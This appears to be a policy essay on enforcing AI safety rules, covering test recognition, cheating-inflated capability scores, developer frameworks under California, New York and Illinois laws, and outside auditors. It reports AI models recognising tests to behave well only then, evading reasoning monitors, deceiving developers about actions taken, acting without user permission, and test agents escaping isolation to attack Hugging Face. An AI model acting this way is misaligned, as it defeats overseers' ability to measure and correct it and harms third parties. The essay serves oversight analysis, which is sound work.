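Volkswagen needed special software to detect emissions tests, but a language model can learn to recognize tests without anyone designing it to. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained two models to reason about a written policy against scheming before they acted. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions, in which a model withholds or distorts relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% in one of them, o3. OpenAI warned that better test recognition might have confounded the results. In an extreme case, a model that behaved well only when it recognized a test could show the same drop by going from recognizing no tests to recognizing 97% of them, without behaving any better the rest of the time.

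The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of recognition in that model than in GPT-6 Astra. It also reports that the newer model is better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

OpenAI's September guidelines advise developers to track whether models recognize tests and to set thresholds that block further work. Such a threshold is easy to game if it counts how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it is being tested, because a model that recognizes every test without mentioning it would pass. Mowshowitz believes that GPT-6 Astra already recognized tests without mentioning them. Monitoring models in ordinary use avoids part of this problem, much as fuel meters did for European cars. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company now monitors its most advanced models in most settings,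 including all internal uses that involve tools. But this monitoring may detect harm only after some of it has occurred.

Cheating can also make a test of ability almost impossible to interpret. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheated tasks counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

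If a rule restricted models with a time horizon above 40 hours, whether it applied to GPT-5.6 Sol would depend entirely on how the test scored cheating. A developer that wanted to avoid the restriction would prefer to count cheating as failure, while one that wanted to advertise the model would prefer the opposite. The overseer should therefore decide how to score cheating before the test and publish the rate of cheating separately.

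### What a sanction means and who bears it

A model has no money to lose, so a fine can't deter it. During training, a low reward changes the model directly, but only in response to behaviour that the grader detects. The developer can also retrain a finished model, withhold its release or withdraw access to it. These measures can prevent harm even if the model does not respond to threats, and they burden the developer and its customers.

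In 2026, OpenAI withdrew access to a model its staff were using for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the model had failed in ways the company's earlier tests did not capture. OpenAI built new tests from these failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done. It also tended to go ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission. OpenAI hopes to reuse the same base model, the version from before reinforcement learning, for further training.

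Such retraining can turn the tests into another leaking score. If OpenAI keeps training new versions until one passes the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, that version may have improved only on those tests. OpenAI would need to reserve some tests for the final decision and limit how many versions it runs on them.

OpenAI makes these decisions and also bears much of the resulting burden. In August OpenAI said a significant number of its Astra training and evaluation jobs remained paused until they met new security requirements, and InfoCom reports that the company described its later pause in training as a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI has introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation before wider internal use of Astra and has promised to slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal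 use to release. An internal advisory group may review the conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

The cancelled release is evidence that OpenAI's safety tests can stop a product. But Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the model would not have been good for users, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back. The case is weaker evidence of what the company would do with a dangerous model that customers wanted.

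ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The assessors get access to internal material such as unreleased models and training data, so their evidence should be much better than that of assessors without such access.

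However, OpenAI chose its assessors, just as the plants in Gujarat chose their auditors. The company also decides whether to release a model, and could do so despite a damning report. It could reduce that risk by committing in advance not to release a model while a serious finding is unresolved, and by letting the assessor who made the finding decide when it has been resolved.

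## Rules that sanction AI developers

The European Union and three American states have passed laws that penalise developers of the most capable AI models. OpenAI can't withdraw these laws, as it could a promise to let assessors block a release. The agent here is the company, which earns revenue and attracts investment by releasing capable models before its competitors do. Its proxy is therefore roughly the capability and sales of its models, while the goal is that the models cause no serious harm.

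### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. Developers must document these models, and if a model poses "systemic risk" they must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through appointed experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

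The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

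New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely copies California's law. According to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, it also gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. New York may therefore be able to tighten its requirements without a new statute. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028.

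Two other California laws, both signed in September 2026, regulate the auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from certain audits.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no legal force, and is separate from an earlier voluntary scheme for federal reviews of new models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the government on 9 September to publish the framework for those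 reviews. As long as the framework stays secret, outsiders can't tell what it means for a model to pass.

| Rule | What triggers a sanction | Who measures, and who pays | Heaviest sanction | Cheapest way to comply without reducing risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Neglecting the duties on risk; refusing information or access | The developer, at its own expense; the Commission can run its own tests | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model | Write thorough assessments and hope the Commission doesn't test |
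| California SB 53 | A missing document, a misleading statement, an unreported incident or a breach of the developer's own framework | The developer, at its own expense | $1 million per violation | Promise little in the framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | The developer, at its own expense | $1 million, then $3 million | Promise little in the framework |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, plus failing to hire an auditor | The developer, and an auditor it chooses and pays | $1 million, then $3 million | Promise little and choose an undemanding auditor |
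| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Misconduct by the auditor | A state agency | The auditor loses its designation or registration | Under SB 813, don't hire a designated auditor |
| White House accord | Nothing | The company and its external auditor | None | Sign |

The American fines are small. The laws fine only companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them. New York had planned fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but an amendment cut both by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. Illinois also forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement, but the penalty is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. By the deterrence condition, even a $1 million fine that is sure to be imposed won't stop a violation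 worth more than that to the developer.

*Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes how enforcement has worked in American privacy and consumer protection. The Federal Trade Commission typically settles with a company that agrees to set up a compliance programme. The company hires staff and pays for expensive audits but changes its products little. After the next violation, it usually pays a relatively small fine and signs a similar settlement. Cohen and colleagues want agencies to order changes to harmful products and to charge the responsible managers personally. They are advocates, and their cases don't come from AI safety, but the Commission's power to restrict a model resembles the first remedy. The penalty clauses in California and Illinois provide only for money.

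The state laws should be judged on transparency as well as on how well they control risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* states that its purpose is "to create more transparency" and that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. Journalists, investors and customers may find a published framework useful even if the state never fines anyone.

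### Thresholds based on training computation

The American laws cover models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and the EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. Training a standard language model takes about 6·N·D operations, where N is the number of adjustable parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just below the American threshold but nearly ten times the European one.

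The amount of computation used to train a model is a good basis for deciding which developers to supervise. A developer usually knows this amount before training starts, and an inspector could check it against electricity use and cloud bills. It is also hard to reduce without changing the model or the training method.

However, developers can change their method by training a small model on the answers of a larger one, or by letting a model reason for longer when people use it, which adds no training computation. California's definition counts the original training run and later modifications such as reinforcement learning, but unlike the preamble to the EU's law, it does not mention the computation used to produce artificial training data.

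The threshold becomes outdated even if nobody games it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, considering whether outsiders can verify who is covered, but only the legislature can change the definitions. The European Commission can change its own threshold and can also designate a model below it based on the model's capabilities.

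The revenue test is harder to defend. A start-up with few customers and billions of dollars from investors could train the most dangerous model in the country without having to write a framework. California and Illinois require such a company to report serious incidents, but their main penalty clauses apply only to "large" developers. New York exempts companies that only build products on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), even if the product makes the model dangerous.

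### Capability scores

When a test decides whether a duty applies to a developer, the developer wants a low score and can get one without falsifying anything. Suppose a model completes a dangerous hacking task in 5% of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will report a 5% success rate. If the tester allows 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If the rule restricts models that succeed at least half the time, whoever chooses the number of attempts can decide whether the rule applies to this model.

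The same is true of the tools, time and instructions that the tester gives the model. A developer can under-test a model and still sell customers its full capability. An overseer should therefore set the test conditions herself, at a level that a well-funded criminal could afford. She should also count the best result anyone has obtained, including any result in the developer's marketing. Even under these conditions, a low score may be wrong, because some models recognise tests.

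No American state sets a capability threshold. In California and Illinois, a developer's framework must describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", so each company can choose both the test and the score that counts as dangerous. The European Commission can test a model itself, through the model's ordinary interface or its source code. It may do this when the developer's information isn't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from its scientific panel. A developer that is careless in its own tests can't know that the Commission will make the same errors.

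The Commission still has to decide how to respond to a bad test result. A temporary restriction is a better first response than a fine, because the measurement is uncertain. If the test was wrong, the developer loses some weeks of sales, whereas releasing a dangerous model may do irreversible harm.

### Compliance with the developer's own framework

The state laws allow fines against a large developer that breaks its own framework. Because the company wrote the rule, this answers the complaint about fair notice. The fines also make it riskier for a developer to advertise safety procedures that its staff don't follow.

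California lets each AI developer write the safety framework that it can be fined for breaking. The law lists ten topics that a framework must address, including thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors, but it does not say how low the risk must be. A stricter framework therefore exposes its developer to more fines. A developer that promises outside tests before every release and skips them once in ten releases breaks the law, while one that promises only to "consider" outside tests and never has any complies.

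A developer can also rewrite its framework. If the change is material, California and Illinois require the developer to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but neither state requires anyone to approve the change.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how much such a document can change. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment and relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports instead. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for this is that a pause by one careful developer may only give the lead to a careless one. But developers are most tempted to skip precautions when their leads are small, so the policy no longer commits Anthropic to pause when pausing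 would matter most.

Anthropic had published a separate framework for SB 53 in December 2025, so the rewrite did not by itself change what California can punish. The law would let Anthropic weaken the SB 53 framework in the same way.

If a developer weakens its written commitments, lawmakers could keep the old version in force for a year unless an outside body approves the change sooner. Developers would respond by promising less in the first place, so the law would also have to set a minimum. The EU's law comes closer to doing this because its duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies whatever the developer has written.

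Audits do not solve the problem either. In Illinois, the audit covers compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure. If a developer commits to little in its framework, even an honest auditor will have to report that the developer kept its commitments.

### The breach at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, an attacker broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought that they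 had mainly been trying to find out how the test scored them.

Hugging Face's disclosure has most of the properties of a good enforcement signal. Hugging Face had no interest in making OpenAI's models look safe, and OpenAI could not have prevented the disclosure by improving a benchmark score or rewriting a policy. More capable models would, if anything, have caused more such disclosures. OpenAI could reliably avoid them only by keeping its models out of other companies' computers, which is part of what sanctions are meant to achieve.

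No automatic sanction depended on it, however. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, but this was its own decision. It is not even clear that California's law required OpenAI to report the breach. The law defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
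- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or damage of $1 billion from the breach, so the first three categories don't apply, but the fourth might. The breach happened during an evaluation designed to measure hacking skills, not to see whether the models would escape. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the models had deceived nobody, and the state's lawyers could argue that a secret message board is a form of deception. According to a California Legislature analysis of SB 53, amendments had limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence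 Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows that New York's Act defines the last two categories in the same words.

### How incident triggers fail

If the breach did count, California's 15-day deadline would have given OpenAI, which discovered it on 20 July, until 4 August to report it, nearly three weeks after Hugging Face told the public. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours, but in Illinois, too, the period starts only when the developer has learned enough to believe that an incident has occurred. A developer that monitors its models less will learn of incidents later and can lawfully report them later. To remove this advantage, a law could count the time from when a reasonably careful developer would have noticed the incident, and treat missing activity logs as a violation.

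Developers may also fail to report incidents. The state laws rightly fine them for this and not for the incident itself, the approach that was also right for falls in nursing homes. But to prove that a developer failed to report an incident, the state has to learn of it from another source. California and Illinois both let members of the public report incidents, but officials there "shall" review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. An official could therefore leave a report like Hugging Face's unread without breaking the law. Developers' reports are exempt from public-records laws, so a victim can't easily check whether the developer has reported the incident.

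Legislators could require officials to review every credible report from a victim and to ask developers to search their logs for the attack, because victims often can't identify the attacker. For example, Hugging Face revealed the break-in, but OpenAI traced it to its own models. A developer that denied involvement and turned out to be responsible would pay a much larger fine than one that had admitted responsibility.

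Victims have their own reasons to keep quiet, such as fear of losing customers. In September Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, which may then hesitate to embarrass the AI developers that buy Nvidia's chips. Employees can also provide information, and California and Illinois protect staff who work on safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation. California's amendments removed this protection for contractors, although some may see the same evidence.

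A sanction triggered by an incident comes too late for the gravest harms, however quickly people report them. California's $1 million fine for concealing a catastrophe is at most 0.1% of the $1 billion in damage that can define one. Victims could sue for more, but the developer might not have the money to pay, as in the example of the factory that explodes.

An overseer therefore has to act on precursors, such as a model leaving its test environment or someone switching off a monitor. As with near misses in factories, fines for reported precursors would discourage reporting. She could instead require the developer to stop the affected work until an outsider has investigated, and fine it only for concealing precursors. The developer would still be tempted to hide them, because a two-week pause may cost a large developer far more than $1 million, so she also needs someone inside the company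 who will see precursors even if the developer tries to hide them.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI reached agreements with METR and three other assessors in November.

Access is the strongest feature of such arrangements. An embedded evaluator can see training records as the company produces them, and might have noticed the unauthorised message board before Hugging Face noticed the attack. An Illinois auditor is entitled to the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes or making copies.

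The selection of evaluators is weaker, because OpenAI chooses them and can replace them later. METR's reputation suggests that OpenAI has not looked for the most lenient evaluator, but future managers might. Random assignment is difficult when only a handful of organisations can do the work, since each would soon know the secrets of every competing developer. A public body could instead assign an evaluator to each developer for several years and forbid the developer to dismiss it.

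METR has said that it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though developers have given it free access and computing credits. An organisation that depends on such access could still lose it by offending a developer. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the audit's result, but an auditor who reports violations may lose next year's contract, which was also a problem in Gujarat. The same law makes large developers share the cost of running the state's programme. Illinois could assign auditors itself and use a similar levy to pay them.

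Evaluators who share an office with the staff they watch may also hope for a job there. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version of the California bill barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version includes a general ban on conflicts of interest, but it stops auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while taking part in the audit. KPMG's recruitment of an inspector suggests that the longer ban was worth keeping.

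The largest gap is that evaluators cannot trigger a sanction, even when a developer has pledged to admit them. The Illinois audit does reach the state, but the developer receives the report first and removes what it considers confidential before sending on the rest. If officials ask for the report itself, the law still entitles them only to a version "with redactions". An evaluator should be able to send a serious finding straight to the regulator, and the law should suspend the release or the training run until the regulator has closed the finding. Because misuse of this power would be harmful, the developer should be able to appeal quickly to a second evaluator.

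SB 813 could supply people for this role, since the state will designate them and can suspend them for conflicts of interest. But the law doesn't require developers to use them. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813*, an earlier version would have created a state commission and provided for audits against an "advanced safety standard". Under the final version, an audit can be used as evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. That gives developers a reason to hire a designated organisation, but also to look for the one most likely to approve.

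### The case against strict outside criteria

Opponents of outside criteria argue that nobody yet knows how to measure what matters. At a hearing on AB 1405, a representative of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards, according to Citizen Portal. She warned that a register without standards would encourage audits of uneven quality. The opponents are partly right, since CAST showed how much harm a plausible but mistaken measure can do. If a legislature had fixed a list of benchmarks in 2024, developers would have trained for them since, and dangerous models might now pass.

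The argument is much weaker against sanctions for refusing access, deleting logs or hiding an incident. An overseer can establish these facts without a science of AI risk, and they affect whether she can learn anything else. The argument also supports temporary restrictions over large fines as long as the tests are poor. SB 813 requires working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing companies to help identify standards, but if legislators wait for a consensus, the companies can delay it.

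Audit costs are a problem mainly for smaller developers. A $2 million audit would be 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 4% for one that earns $50 million. The states avoid this problem by exempting smaller companies, but that also exempts dangerous start-ups. A levy proportional to training computation would spread the cost without exempting anyone who trains a very large model.

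Supervising auditors also costs money. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports an official estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for the July 2025 version of the bill. If 50 auditors had to cover that through fees, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which could drive out the small non-profits that have the least to gain from pleasing developers.

Complying with several state laws also costs more than complying with one national law. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the state laws a patchwork and notes that Illinois passed its law despite strong opposition from the Trump administration. In September, MLex (2026) reported that California's governor and major AI companies were calling for national standards while federal legislation remained stalled. One national rule would spare developers duplicate audits, but its effect on safety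 would depend on whether its criterion was stronger or weaker than those in the state laws it replaced.

There are also legitimate reasons to keep audits confidential. Test results may reveal how to get help with a biological weapon, and each additional person with access to a model's weights makes theft more likely. The Illinois rules on reading documents at the company's premises reduce that risk, but an auditor without notes or copies has little to show a court. Cohen and colleagues point out that agencies already struggle to collect evidence that would hold up at trial. Illinois requires the developer to keep the full audit report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards. It would be safer for the auditor to deposit a sealed copy of the report and the underlying records with a court, which would open them only if the state brought a case.
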